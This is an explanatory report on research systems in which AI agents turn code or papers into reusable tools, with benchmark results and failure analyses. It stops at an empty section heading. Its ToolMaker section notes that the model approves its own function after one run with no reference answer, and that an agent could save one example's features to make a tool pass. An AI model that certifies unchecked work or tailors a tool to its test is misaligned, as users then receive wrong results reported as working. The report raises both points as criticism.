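# AI agents that create their own tools: from research papers to working code, and the gap to production use

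## What it means for an agent to make its own tool

An AI agent makes its own tool when it writes a program, tests it and stores it for use in later tasks. Software engineers usually decide which operations an agent should have, write the functions and connect them to the model. Since 2023, researchers have been giving parts of this work to the agent. The first systems wrote short functions for puzzles and games. Newer ones take a research paper and its published code, install the software and turn it into a tool that an agent can call.

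### The parts of an agent

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces text. It cannot open a file or run a calculation by itself. An agent is a language model run in a loop, in which the model chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again. The program around the model, called the harness, supplies the prompt and the available actions, runs the model's commands and determines when a task is over. Some researchers, including Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) in their survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, prefer the word "scaffold".

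The model acts through tool calls. It writes a structured message with a tool's name and values for its inputs, and the harness reads the message, runs the program and adds the output to the text the model sees next. *OpaqueToolsBench* (2026) divides a tool into a name, documentation, a list of parameters and an executable function. The model chooses tools based on their descriptions, so calls to a correct function can still fail if its documentation is misleading. Ren and colleagues cite work that found that many failed calls come from mismatches between documentation and function, not from faulty code.

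Tools can sit inside the harness or on a separate service. According to *tok* (2026), a paper on a text notation for business processes, the Model Context Protocol (MCP) standardises how an application offers tools, resources and prompts to a model. An MCP server is a service that offers tools this way to any agent whose harness supports the protocol.

The remaining terms come from ordinary software work. A repository is the published folder of code, documentation and settings that accompanies a paper or project. A dependency is any outside software, data or model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) that a program needs to run. The environment is the operating system, packages, drivers and files in which the program runs. Engineers often isolate an environment in a container, and a container snapshot is a saved copy that they can restore exactly. A unit test calls a function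 with a known input and compares the output with the expected one. A test is held-out if the agent never saw its inputs and expected results while building the function.

### A tool, and what people mistake for one

The survey *What Are Tools Anyway?* (2024) defines a tool as a function interface to a program that runs outside the model. This covers calculators and search engines, but also a function that an agent writes, runs once and never uses again, so a study of tool creation needs a narrower definition. *Unsupervised Tool Evolution for Coding Agents in Data-Lake Analytics* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines a tool as a named, callable program that joins the agent's available actions and stays there across tasks. The agent can then run a whole procedure in one action without working it out again. An agent's tool library is the set of tools it has kept.

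Yang and colleagues illustrate the benefit of keeping tools with an analyst who asks which metropolitan area accounts for the largest share of its state's fraud reports. The answer is in 52 files with irregular headers, among thousands of others. An agent that opens and cleans them one by one runs out of its 30 permitted steps, and at the next question it starts over because it didn't save its scripts. When they gave Anthropic's Sonnet 5 a library of tools built in advance for the same data, and allowed it 15 steps per question, its accuracy rose by 21.7 points on LakeQA, a benchmark of questions over 4,180 tables.

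Those discarded scripts are one-off code. Models routinely write and run a program to do a calculation. The program may well contain a clearly named function, but that function isn't a tool if it is discarded once the model has answered.

A skill is a stored written procedure, sometimes with scripts attached, that the agent reads and then follows. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes it from a tool, which provides a callable implementation of a procedure. Anyone can test a tool by running it on a known input and inspecting the output, but a skill has effects only through the model that reads it. In practice, systems often combine the two. The library of Yang and colleagues pairs its tools with a skill file that explains when to use them, and if the agent ignores a new tool, the system rewrites the explanation before abandoning the tool.

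Choosing an existing tool from a catalogue is also a separate problem. *Retrieval Models Aren't Tool-Savvy* (2025) measures how well search systems find the right tool in a large collection that includes machine-learning models from Hugging Face and functions written by GPT-4. Who wrote a tool makes no difference to the search system. But a bad tool can do more damage than a bad choice, because once stored it can spoil every task that calls it, not just one. Ren and colleagues therefore treat choosing, refining and creating tools as three activities, and warn that stored errors compound through reuse.

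Live-SWE-agent, a 2025 system that fixes reported software bugs, is a borderline case. It writes helper programs for searching and editing code as it works, and mostly reuses them later in the same repair. Zhou and colleagues count reuse within a task as a lasting change to the agent. Under the definition above, a helper program becomes a tool only if the agent keeps it after the repair. The stricter definition seems better here because the agent can still see the conditions it wrote the program for during that task, but may not be able to in the next one.

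An agent that writes a wrapper around somebody else's program has created a tool, because the wrapper has its own name, inputs and behaviour, and the agent can keep it. *CREATOR* (Qian, Han and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that used an existing weather query to build a function that returns the average temperature. Responsibility for the correctness of such a tool is split, since a fault may lie in the wrapper or in the program underneath. Nearly all tools built from scientific repositories are of this kind.

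A saved prompt is not a tool, because it is text that enters the model's input and nothing runs when the model reads it. It becomes a tool if someone puts it inside a function that sends it to a second model and returns the reply. *Scaffolded Language Models with Language Supervision for Mixed-Autonomy* (2024) allows for this by stating that a tool can be another language model.

### The systems of 2023

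Four systems that first appeared in 2023 established the idea, and each wrote its tools from scratch. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models as Tool Makers*, split the work between an expensive model and a cheap one. In their method, LATM, GPT-4 wrote a general Python function for a task from three solved examples, then wrote unit tests from three more. If the tests passed, GPT-4 packaged the function with sample calls, and GPT-3.5 Turbo used the package on new questions. The accuracies below are percentages on 240 held-out questions per task. Without a tool, the models reasoned step by step in text on the first four tasks; on the last two, they saw a few solved examples and answered directly.

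| Task | What the tool does | GPT-3.5 Turbo without tool | GPT-3.5 Turbo with tool | GPT-4 without tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering five objects from clues | Tries every order | 66.4 | 79.7 | 88.8 |
| Tracking swapped objects | Simulates the swaps | 61.6 | 99.6 | 100.0 |
| Closing open brackets | Keeps a stack | 20.4 | 92.2 | 63.6 |
| Sorting words | Sorts | 59.2 | 98.3 | 90.9 |
| Finding a number from its remainders | Tries every number | 0.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
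| Scheduling a meeting | Intersects free times | 18.9 | 100.0 | 55.6 |

With a tool, the cheap model beat the unaided expensive one on four of the six tasks. Making the tools was harder than using them. GPT-4 produced a function that passed its tests in 25 of 30 attempts. GPT-3.5 Turbo did so in 15 and failed every time on three tasks. On the hard tasks, it failed mainly because its functions worked only on the examples it had seen. Self-correction, in which a model runs its code, reads the error and rewrites the code, contributed almost nothing at the time. Cai and colleagues saw error messages lead to a successful correction in 2 of 60 trials. Their test stage could repair only the calls to the function.

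LATM also had a dispatcher, a cheap model that decided whether a stored tool fitted an incoming question or the system needed a new one. Its accuracy was about 96% on a mixture of tasks that were easy to tell apart.

CREATOR separated making a tool from using it. The model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, first wrote a general function for the type of problem, then wrote the call with the actual numbers. An interpreter ran both, and the model revised them if there was an error. On MATH, a set of competition problems, this method scored 59.7%, compared with 53.9% for one-off programs with the same chance to fix errors. Separating the steps accounts for only part of this gain, because a version that wrote the function and call together scored 57.2%. On the 2,000 new questions that Qian and colleagues built to require tool creation, the combined version did slightly better than the separated one when neither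 had hints (64.5% against 63.8%).

Their transfer experiment is more relevant to keeping tools. It used 100 sets of three questions, and each set presented the same underlying concept in three different stories. When the model received a tool from one question to use on the other two, accuracy rose from 63.0% to 78.3%; 39 sets improved and 2 got worse. However, the experimenters passed on only correct tools, while an agent at work has to find out for itself which of its tools are correct.

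CREATOR normally made a new tool for each problem. *CRAFT* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) built a lasting collection instead. GPT-4 wrote code to solve a varied sample of training problems. The system discarded wrong solutions, GPT-4 rewrote the rest as general functions, and the system checked these again and removed duplicates. For each new question, the model generated a likely name and description for a helpful function, and the system searched the collection using these and the question itself. In one example, about the smallest number of actors in a table of films, newly written code crashed on an empty row, while a stored function returned the right answer. On questions about images, CRAFT improved on the best competing method by 43.16% in relative terms, measured by F1, a measure of answer accuracy. *Evolving from Tool User to Creator via Training-Free Experience Reuse* (Shen,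 Chen and colleagues, 2026) later mistakenly grouped CRAFT with systems whose tools vanish after use, although CRAFT's central feature is its stored collection.

Voyager, from Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023), played the video game Minecraft. GPT-4 proposed a goal, wrote a program to achieve it, and revised the program using error messages and the state of the game after each run. A second instance of GPT-4 judged whether the goal had been met. If it had, Voyager saved the program in a library under a description of what it did, and retrieved the five most relevant programs for each later goal. Wang and colleagues call these programs "skills", but they are tools in this report's sense because they are named, callable and kept.

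The library helped most in a new world, where the agent started with an empty inventory and four unfamiliar tasks. With the library, the agent completed every task in all three attempts, taking 18 to 21 rounds of prompting on average. Without the library, it needed 26 to 36 rounds and failed one attempt. AutoGPT, a rival agent, completed none of the tasks without Voyager's library but succeeded in some attempts at three of them with it. Three attempts per task is weak evidence for the size of the effect, but the AutoGPT result shows that a stored program can be useful to an agent that did not write it.

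### Why small functions did not reach scientific software

The functions in these libraries were tiny. LATM prompted GPT-4 to use "only standard python libraries". Its word-sorting tool is a single line that calls Python's built-in sort, and its remainder tool counts up from zero until it finds a number that fits. Yuan and colleagues report the low complexity of their tools as a strength, and for their purposes it was.

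A program that outlines tumours in medical scans may run to thousands of lines across many files and depend on system packages and graphics drivers. It also needs model weights trained on patient images, which an agent has to download because it can't write them from a description of the method. The 2023 systems didn't face this problem because the software they relied on was already set up. Voyager controlled its character through an existing programming interface, and CRAFT's image functions called a ready-made class for asking questions about pictures.

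Results were also easy to check. LATM and CRAFT used problems with known answers, and Voyager's judge could look at what the character was carrying. An agent that has just installed an unfamiliar research program often has no known answer to compare against. Qian and colleagues wrote at the time that models could already generate a full project pipeline, but that whether it ran and was correct remained "questionable". Ren and colleagues likewise call making code executable "the actual bottleneck". *LLM Agents Making Agent Tools* (2025) addressed this problem with ToolMaker, which starts from a paper's code repository instead of an empty file.

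### The stages a tool passes through

Starting from existing software adds steps to making a tool, and an attempt can fail at any of them. *ToolRosella* (2026) describes a system that analyses a repository, builds an interface, tests it by running it and repairs what fails. Even after repeated repair, the system converted only 61.5% of 122 scientific repositories. The full process has six stages, and "working" means something different at each.

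1. Obtain the code. The agent downloads the repository, or writes the program itself if only the paper exists. At this point it has files, which may or may not be complete.
2. Install it. The agent assembles the dependencies in an environment where the program can start.
3. Wrap it. The agent writes a function with a name, parameters and documentation, so that one call does what previously took a series of commands. A successful call shows that the function returns something.
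4. Check it. Someone, or some program, compares the output with results known to be right. A tool has conformance if it gives correct results on held-out inputs for the capability it was built for.
5. Keep it. The system stores the tool so that it will run again later. Designs differ in what they store. According to *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents* (2026), CRAFT saves a function, its documentation and four numerical vectors for searching. Shen and colleagues also save the dependencies and test results. Scientific software may need a container snapshot too.
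6. Put it into use. Promotion is the decision to let a newly made tool into live use, where other work will depend on it.

Passing unit tests is a weak reason to promote a tool. A tool can pass them and still read a table at the wrong level of detail, or the agent may never call it. Yang and colleagues therefore rerun the questions that prompted a new tool. They keep the tool only if at least one rerun meets three conditions: the agent calls the tool, it finishes without many extra steps, and, if its answer has changed, the record of the run does not support the old answer over the new one. They had no correct answers to compare against, so this procedure can still admit a tool that is wrong.

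## From a paper's repository to a callable tool

*LLM Agents Making Agent Tools* presents ToolMaker, which takes a repository and a short request and returns a container in which the software runs, along with a Python function that carries out the request inside it. Its developers work in medical AI, where many programs are public but the researchers who could use them often lack the skills to install them. Most steps ran on the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model, wrote the plan and the first draft of each function.

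### From a request to a first draft

A person has to write the tool definition, which contains a sentence describing the task, the repository's address, a list of inputs with an example value for each, and a description of what the function should return.

One of the developers' tasks concerned STAMP, a package for training models that predict a tumour's biological markers from microscope images of tissue. They asked for a function that trains such a model from a folder of images, a table of clinical data, a table describing the images, the name of the column to predict, and a path for saving the trained model. The example values pointed to breast cancer images and a column about the gene TP53. The function had to return the number of parameters in the trained model. ToolMaker wasn't given the correct number, and it never receives the correct answer for any task's example, because the developers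 wanted it to handle tasks that nobody has solved yet.

ToolMaker tracks a state s = (h, e), where h is the conversation history (all messages so far, in order) and e is the state of the container. A call to the model reads h and adds one message to it, without changing e. A command run in the container produces a new state e′ and returns an observation, such as the command's printed output. Reading a file leaves the container unchanged (e′ = e), but installing a package changes it. An agent both calls the model and runs commands, so it can change h and e. Because ToolMaker stores the two separately, it can undo changes to the container while keeping the conversation history, or clear the history while keeping the installed software.

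The first agent installs the repository in a fresh container with Python 3.12. It copies the repository, follows the README (the project's introductory instructions), and installs the dependencies. Its prompt includes the eventual task, so that it can download the right model weights, and an instruction not to start the task yet. ToolMaker saves the result as a container snapshot, written ē. It also combines every command that changed the container into a script, so that someone else can rebuild the environment from scratch.

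After installing the software, ToolMaker discards the conversation and starts a second agent with the tool definition and a short summary of the installation. Installing research software produces many messages, and most of them are useless for writing the function. Keeping them would take up room in the model's context at every later step.

This agent explores the repository and reads the files relevant to the task. The model then writes a numbered plan and a function that follows it. ToolMaker keeps the history across these three steps because the plan depends on what the agent found and the code depends on the plan. The prompts steer the model towards writing a thin wrapper. The function should run the repository's own command-line program if there is one, import existing functions if there isn't, and reimplement the functionality only as a last resort. It should also print plenty of progress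 messages to help diagnose problems later.

### The self-correction loop

The first draft usually needs work, so ToolMaker puts it through a loop. Each round has six steps.

1. Restore. ToolMaker returns the container to the snapshot ē. It returns the conversation to the point just after the plan, then adds the current code and a summary of each earlier attempt.
2. Run. It calls the function with the example inputs from the tool definition.
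3. Assess. The model reads the returned result and the printed output, and decides whether the function did its job. If so, the loop ends and the tool is finished.
4. Diagnose. If not, an agent looks around the container as the failed run left it, including any half-finished files, and proposes a fix. When it can't find the cause, it can propose extra logging for the next run.
5. Rewrite. The model writes a new version of the function.
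6. Summarise. The model describes the problem and the attempted fix in one paragraph, and ToolMaker discards the rest of that round's conversation.

ToolMaker restores the container before each run, which erases any manual repairs, so a fix has to go into the function itself. This makes the loop stricter than ordinary debugging, in which a programmer may fix a problem by hand, perhaps by creating a missing folder, then forget about it and later find that the program fails on other machines.

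The STAMP task shows why this matters. STAMP first extracts features from tissue images, which are lists of numbers that describe the images, and then trains its classifier on those features. The dataset contained only images, and ToolMaker's function initially lacked the extraction step. Over nine corrections, the model worked out that it had to extract the features first and rewrote the function to do both steps. An agent that could leave files in the container might have extracted the example's features once and saved them there, producing a tool that worked only for that example. Building the function took 33 actions, about 1.25 million tokens (the units in which models process text) and $2.27.

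The developers then tried the function on three calls they had not given ToolMaker, which used colorectal cancer data and different markers. It passed all nine tests. The tests checked that each call finished without an error and saved a model with the right number of parameters, but they did not measure how well the model predicted anything.

The assessment in step 3 is the weakest part of the design. The model that wrote the function also approves it, after one call and with no correct answer to compare against. It can spot a crash, an empty result or a list where there should be a number. A wrong but believable number is much harder to spot, because the model can only judge whether the result is plausible.

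### What TM-Bench measures

To test ToolMaker, its developers built TM-Bench, a set of 15 tasks. Six come from pathology, two from radiology and two from the study of genes and proteins. The other five include retinal imaging and text prediction. Each task has two or three held-out calls, 42 in total, and 124 unit tests check the results. A tool counts as correct only if it passes every test for its task.

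No other system did quite the same job, so the developers adapted OpenHands, an open-source coding agent. It was then among the best at SWE-bench, a benchmark of reported bugs in software whose dependencies are already installed. They gave it much the same instructions and asked it for an installation script and a function.

| System | Model | Correct tools (of 15) | Calls passed (of 42) | Unit tests passed (of 124) | Average cost per tool |
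|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToolMaker | GPT-4o | 12 | 37 | 116 | $0.94 |
| ToolMaker with paper summary | GPT-4o | 11 | 34 | 113 | $0.71 |
| ToolMaker | o3-mini | 9 | 28 | 107 | $0.55 |
| OpenHands | GPT-4o | 3 | 9 | 31 | $0.15 |
| OpenHands with paper summary | GPT-4o | 3 | 9 | 31 | $0.12 |
| OpenHands | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2 | 6 | 19 | $0.13 |
| OpenHands | o3-mini | 1 | 2 | 15 | $0.04 |

With the same model, ToolMaker made four times as many correct tools as OpenHands. Much of the difference arose during installation. In seven of the 15 tasks, the installation script that OpenHands wrote crashed in a fresh container, so its function never ran. ToolMaker has an advantage here because its harness records the installation commands as the agent runs them, while OpenHands had to write out the complete sequence itself. OpenHands also decided for itself how much to test. It took an average of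 7.5 actions per tool, against 21.8 for ToolMaker, and only 1.9 with o3-mini.

ToolMaker's average cost was about six times that of OpenHands, but the gap is smaller when the total cost is divided by the number of correct tools, at about $1.18 for ToolMaker and $0.75 for OpenHands. The three tools that OpenHands got right were among the cheapest for ToolMaker to make. For the harder repositories, the alternative is to have a person do the work, and a few dollars is very little compared with the cost of their time.

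In the main experiment, ToolMaker received no text from the paper itself. When the developers added a summary written for the task, the average number of actions fell from 21.8 to 18.1, and STAMP training needed five corrections instead of nine. The number of correct tools fell by one, which is too small a difference to conclude that summaries do harm, but there is no sign that they improve correctness. If a repository is complete, its code and documentation already contain most of what the agent needs.

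The comparison with OpenHands doesn't isolate the effect of the loop, because the two systems differ in many ways. The developers didn't report results for a version of ToolMaker without the loop.

### The three tools that failed

ToolMaker failed on three tasks, in two different ways. The first was nnU-Net, a program that trains models to outline organs and tumours in medical scans. Both held-out calls ended in an error and produced no trained model. ToolMaker spent more on this task than on any other, $2.90 over nine corrections. With o3-mini, it made 30 corrections and still failed. All seven configurations in the table failed every nnU-Net test.

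A failure like this is at least easy to notice. The other two tools ran without errors and returned results of the right type, but the numbers were wrong.

One tool was based on PathFinder, which tests whether a proposed marker in tissue images predicts how long patients survive. ToolMaker's function returned a p-value, the usual measure of statistical significance, that was wrong on both held-out calls, and a researcher using the tool would have had no warning. All six configurations that installed PathFinder passed and failed the same tests. This may mean that the task description was ambiguous and every agent misread it in the same way.

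The other tool predicted which parts of a protein touch each other when it folds. It was correct on two of its three held-out calls. The third contained a mask token, a symbol that stands for a hidden part of the sequence, which the example in the tool definition lacked. The tool accepted the input and returned incorrect values. When the developers added a mask token to the example and ran ToolMaker again, the new tool passed every test. They concluded that the example has to be representative of the task. That is sound advice, but following it requires anticipating unusual inputs, and ToolMaker is meant for people who don't know the software well.

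These failures also suggest that the score of 12 out of 15 may be too high. Some tests compare the output with known values, such as those for CONCH and UNI, two models that turn pathology images into features. Tests for other tasks are much weaker. For MedSSS, a medical language model, they check that the call finished and returned text. For TabPFN, which makes predictions from tables, they check the number and type of the predicted probabilities, but not the accuracy that the tool also reports. Of the eight unit tests that ToolMaker failed, four were for nnU-Net and the other four compared values. If more tests had compared values, some of the 12 correct tools might have failed too.

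The choice of repositories also raises the score. The developers included only software they had managed to install and use themselves, to make sure each task was possible. This is reasonable for comparing two agents, but a repository that someone picks from GitHub may not work at all. On the other hand, GPT-4o is long out of date, and a 2026 model would probably install and debug software more reliably. It would still approve its own work after a single example unless the designers also changed the check.

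### Paper2Agent uses tutorials as an answer key

Many repositories include tutorials that run the software on sample data and show the correct output. *Interactive and Reliable AI Agents* (Miao, Davis and colleagues, 2025) introduces Paper2Agent, a system that creates tools from these tutorials and checks the tools against the tutorials' outputs.

Paper2Agent runs on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and uses one agent to coordinate four others. The first sets up the environment. The second searches the repository for tutorials worth using, which the system then runs from start to finish, recording their inputs, outputs and figures. The third turns each reusable step into a function, replacing fixed values such as a file name with parameters. The fourth writes tests from the tutorial's own examples, compares the results with the recorded ones and fixes what doesn't match.

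Paper2Agent leaves out any function that keeps failing. It links each remaining function to the original source code and locks it, so the same stored code runs for every later question. Locking avoids a common problem with coding agents, which may write slightly different code each time someone asks the same question. Leaving out failures makes the finished collection more reliable, but it also makes the number of finished tools a poor measure of how often the conversion succeeds.

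The result is an MCP server, which users can reach online without installing anything. It provides the tools, the paper's text and data, and prompts that specify the order in which to use the tools. For Scanpy, a package for analysing gene activity in individual cells, Paper2Agent made seven tools in about 45 minutes and a prompt for the usual sequence of cleaning, normalising and grouping the data. Miao and colleagues tried the Scanpy server on three public datasets that weren't in the Scanpy repository. Its outputs matched those that researchers got by following the official tutorials by hand.

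Paper2Agent's main test was AlphaGenome, a Google DeepMind model that predicts how a change in DNA affects gene activity. Paper2Agent produced 22 tools in about three hours on a laptop, without human help. Installation was easier than in TM-Bench because the AlphaGenome code sends requests to an online service, so there were no large model weights to download or graphics drivers to configure.

Miao and colleagues then tested their agent on 15 questions from the AlphaGenome tutorial and 15 new ones. A typical question asked for a particular score, given a position in the genome and a type of cell. They worked out the correct answers by writing and running the code themselves. They compared their agent with Claude Code, which had a copy of the repository, and Biomni, a general agent for biomedical research. All three used Claude Sonnet 4, a model from May 2025.

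| Questions | Agent with Paper2Agent's tools | Claude Code with the repository | Biomni |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 from the tutorial | 15 correct | 9 correct | 6 correct |
| 15 new | 15 correct | 12 correct | 9 correct |

Since the underlying model was the same, the prepared tools are the most likely reason for the difference. Claude Code had to write new code for every question and was instructed not to copy answers from the tutorials. The agent with tools was also faster on the new questions, with a median speed-up of 3.2 times over Claude Code and 4.6 times over Biomni, not counting the three hours it took to make the tools.

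The new questions changed the position, the mutation or the tissue, but they called for the same kinds of calculation as the tutorial. The perfect score is therefore good evidence that these tools handle new inputs, the sort of check that ToolMaker's protein tool failed, but it doesn't show how Paper2Agent would do on a messier repository. Miao and colleagues acknowledge that Paper2Agent can't make reliable tools from code that is incomplete, badly documented or broken, and they suggest that the ease of conversion could be a measure of a paper's reproducibility. A repository without tutorials would be a problem even if its code were perfect, because Paper2Agent would have nothing to extract or compare with.

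### A correct tool and a disputed conclusion

An agent can misinterpret a tool's output even when the numbers are correct. Miao and colleagues asked the AlphaGenome agent to explain why a variant on chromosome 1 is associated with LDL cholesterol. It named SORT1 as the most likely gene responsible, whereas the original AlphaGenome paper had emphasised two neighbouring genes, CELSR2 and PSRC1.

The agent gave two reasons for choosing SORT1. AlphaGenome predicted a very strong effect on SORT1 in the liver, with a score of 0.99982 on a scale that compares the variant with others. SORT1 also makes a protein that is directly involved in releasing LDL from the liver. But CELSR2 and PSRC1 both scored slightly higher, at 0.99998, so the scores alone are not a reason to choose SORT1 over them. The agent presumably chose it for the second reason, which rests on general knowledge of biology rather than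 AlphaGenome's calculations.

Miao and colleagues looked for independent evidence in GTEx, a database that links genetic variants to gene activity in human tissues. The variant is associated with the activity of all three genes in the liver, with the strongest statistical association for SORT1. This gives the agent's answer some support, but they point out that cases with several affected genes are hard to settle. They present the disagreement as a strength of Paper2Agent because the system lets readers re-examine published conclusions with a single prompt. That is fair as long as readers can distinguish the scores, which came from a tool Paper2Agent had tested, from the untested reasoning that led from those scores to SORT1.

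In a second demonstration, Paper2Agent converted the data from a genetic study of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) into a server. Claude Code used it with the AlphaGenome server to narrow 209 candidate variants down to one, which AlphaGenome predicts will change how cells process a gene called MPHOSPH9. This is a useful hypothesis, and combining two papers this way could save weeks of work. But the mechanism is still only a prediction, with no laboratory experiment to support it.

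### Finding the repository as well

ToolMaker and Paper2Agent both need someone to choose the repository. An earlier system, *GITAGENT* (Lyu, Cong and colleagues, 2023), tried to choose it automatically. It divided the work into four phases: search, setup, apply and store. Given a user's question, the agent first checks the repositories it has stored, then searches GitHub by name or topic and reads the candidates' README files. It installs the repository it chooses in a container and uses it to answer the question. Afterwards it stores the container with a description and notes on what it learned.

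When something goes wrong, GitAgent searches GitHub projects' public records of reported problems and proposed code changes for a solution. In one case, the official instructions for building the environment of a photo-restoration program were out of date, and a working version existed only in a proposed change that the project had never adopted. GitAgent sometimes found that version, but at other times it tried to patch the broken file and failed.

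Lyu and colleagues tested GitAgent with GPT-4 on 30 questions about four repositories, running each question five times. It succeeded in 69.4% of runs on average. The success rate was 100% for Sniffles, a genetics program, and between 63% and 70% for the other three. They describe three types of failure:

- The agent chose the wrong repository. For questions about Qlib, a research platform for investment, it sometimes picked a similar-looking trading program that lacked the necessary models.
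- It couldn't set up the environment, as with the photo program.
- It configured the software incorrectly, for example with the wrong range of dates or a file path that didn't exist.

The average covers only four repositories, so it mainly reflects which ones Lyu and colleagues chose. GitAgent also doesn't make a complete tool. It keeps an installed repository and some notes, but no function with defined inputs, so the agent has to work out the right commands again for each question. With the photo program, for example, setup succeeded in 85% of runs, but the agent answered the question in only 63.3%.

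### Converting repositories in bulk

Two later systems, from overlapping groups of researchers, better show how often conversion works across a wide range of software. *Code2MCP* (Ouyang, Yue and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to try to turn each of 50 repositories from ten scientific fields into an MCP server. One agent analyses the code and lists functions that would make good tools, another writes the server and its tests, and a third runs the tests. If they fail, a reviewing agent works out which parts of which files to change. The system rewrites only those parts, so that a repair is less likely to break working code.

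Code2MCP counted a conversion as successful if the environment could be rebuilt, the server started, and at least three functions described in the documentation worked when called automatically. These functions were chosen before the conversion, so the system couldn't get credit for whatever happened to be easy. It succeeded with 32 of the 50 repositories, or 64%. Rates ranged from 40% in physics to 80% in mathematics, astronomy and linguistics, where more of the software consists of well-organised libraries.

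Ouyang and colleagues gave each of the 18 failed repositories one or more of six labels. Problems with the environment and mistakes about how to call a function accounted for more than half of the labels assigned. The other four labels covered faulty imports, bugs in the original software, servers that violated the MCP standard, and repositories that are unsuitable as tools, even with debugging, because they need a person to click through windows or type answers.

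*ToolRosella* (2026) applied a similar process to 122 repositories and converted 41 of them (33.6%) on the first attempt. Three rounds of repair raised the total to 75, the 61.5% already mentioned. More than half of the gain came in the first round of repair.

The clearest evidence for the value of a self-correction loop comes from ToolRosella and Code2MCP. ToolRosella's loop repaired 34 of 81 repositories that had failed at first, and Code2MCP's repaired 8 of 19, which is 42% in both cases. Ouyang and colleagues write that their loop repairs most initial failures within three rounds, but they base this on five selected repositories. Still, 42% is a large improvement on LATM, where self-correction almost never worked.

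The ToolRosella paper also reports two comparisons. The first is with GPT-5.3-Codex, a newer coding model from OpenAI, which converted only 10 repositories (8.2%). The model had to write the whole server in a single pass, without running the code and correcting it, so the low rate is stronger evidence that running code matters than that the model is weak.

The second comparison was with engineers who could use the same model as an assistant. They converted 110 repositories (90.2%) and took 31.6 minutes on average, compared with 7.2 for ToolRosella. The engineers could therefore convert most of the repositories that ToolRosella could not. ToolRosella's success rate is at most 68% if we count only the 110 repositories that the engineers converted, which is closer to how TM-Bench selected its tasks.

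| System | Repositories | What counts as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitAgent | 4, chosen by the researchers | The agent answers the user's question | 69.4% of runs |
| ToolMaker | Software the researchers could install | The function passes every held-out test | 12 of 15 tools |
| Code2MCP | 50, from ten fields | At least three documented functions work | 32 of 50 repositories |
| ToolRosella | 122, from 35 subfields | At least three tools return valid outputs | 75 of 122 repositories |

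These percentages shouldn't be ranked against each other because they use different definitions of success. ToolRosella counts a repository with twenty useful functions as a success if three of them work, while a ToolMaker tool fails if it gets a single number wrong. Paper2Agent isn't in the table because it reports individual cases and no overall success rate.

ToolRosella also tested whether other agents benefit from the converted tools by giving the tools to three existing systems without changing anything else. RepoMaster, which works directly with code repositories, went from completing 16.3% of a set of scientific tasks to 81.5%. OpenAgents went from 22.0% to 82.0%, and OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent, from 1.3% to 77.9%. ToolRosella's own planning agent reached 84.0%. However, the tools came from all 122 repositories, and engineers had completed the ones that ToolRosella couldn't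 convert. The experiment therefore shows how useful such tools are once they exist, but an agent relying on automatic conversion alone would have had far fewer of them.

Missing or incompatible dependencies and other problems with the environment caused 61 of ToolRosella's 81 initial failures. The most common error by far was that Python couldn't find a module. Mistakes in the code and errors while running it caused the other 20 failures. A loop can keep rewriting a faulty wrapper, but it can't restore a download that no longer exists or recover a system setting that the original programmers never wrote down.

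## Writing the code when only the paper exists

ToolMaker and Paper2Agent start from existing code. When researchers publish a method without its code, an agent has to write the program from the paper's description, with no original to run or compare against. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to check what 687 papers from NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, had released, and found that about 13% came with public data but no code. People find this hard too. *RECLAIM* cites a 2019 study in which Edward Raff reproduced 162 of 255 papers without using the original code.

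### What papers leave out

Researchers write papers to explain a finding, and tend to skip steps that seem routine. Suppose a paper on a blood test contains the sentence "We standardised the readings, excluding values above 20, and flagged samples scoring above 1.3." Standardising a reading means subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the readings are. In this example, the readings are 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 and 30.

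One programmer removes the 30 first. The other five readings have a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 2.83, so the reading of 10 scores (10 − 6) / 2.83 = 1.41, and the program flags it. Another programmer calculates the mean and standard deviation from all six readings and then removes the 30. That mean is 10, so the same reading scores 0 and the program flags nothing. Both programs fit the sentence and run without errors.

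Programmers who agree on the order can still get different answers, because two standard Python packages calculate standard deviation differently. NumPy divides by the number of readings, while pandas divides by one fewer. With pandas, the program that removes the 30 at the start gives the reading of 10 a score of 1.26, just below the threshold.

Xiang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *SciReplicate-Bench*, compared the algorithms in 36 language-processing papers with the published code and found four kinds of missing detail:

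- settings, such as thresholds and batch sizes
- numerical safeguards, such as what to do about division by zero
- implementation choices, such as how to split the data or treat unusual inputs
- programming strategy, such as when to stop training early

They then added the missing details to the prompt, along with notes on the rarer cases where paper and code disagreed. DeepSeek-V3's success rate rose from 22% to 47%, but GPT-4o-mini's rose by only 5 percentage points and o3-mini's by only 4. Gaps in the papers therefore explain many of DeepSeek-V3's failures, but all three models still failed more than half of the tasks.

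### Understanding a method and implementing it

SciReplicate-Bench consists of 100 tasks from those papers. Each task is to write a single function, given the rest of the paper's repository, which is easier than writing a whole program. Xiang and colleagues divided the work between two agents. A Paper Agent searches the paper and the works it cites for missing details and writes a report. A Code Agent uses the report, searches the repository and the web, writes the function and runs it to find errors.

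They measured understanding and execution separately. For understanding, the model labels each part of its code with a comment that explains the reasoning. The comments become points in a graph, with a link wherever one part of the code uses a value from another. GPT-4o matches the points with those in a reference graph, and complex steps count for more. For execution, the function must give the same output as the original on all ten test cases. These are the percentages for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model tested:

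| Setup | Understanding | Execution |
|---|---|---|
| No agents | 73.9 | 7 |
| Paper Agent only | 73.6 | 5 |
| Code Agent only | 78.4 | 32 |
| Both agents | 79.4 | 39 |

Xiang and colleagues conclude that models understand the algorithms but struggle to implement them. The understanding score is weak evidence for this because they prompt the model to derive its comments from the paper's description, so it could score well by paraphrasing the paper in comments above faulty code. The execution score may be a little too low, since a valid implementation can fail if its output differs slightly from the original's.

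The Code Agent accounted for most of the improvement, partly because it could find existing functions in the repository, which an agent with only the paper cannot do.

### How PaperBench scores a replication

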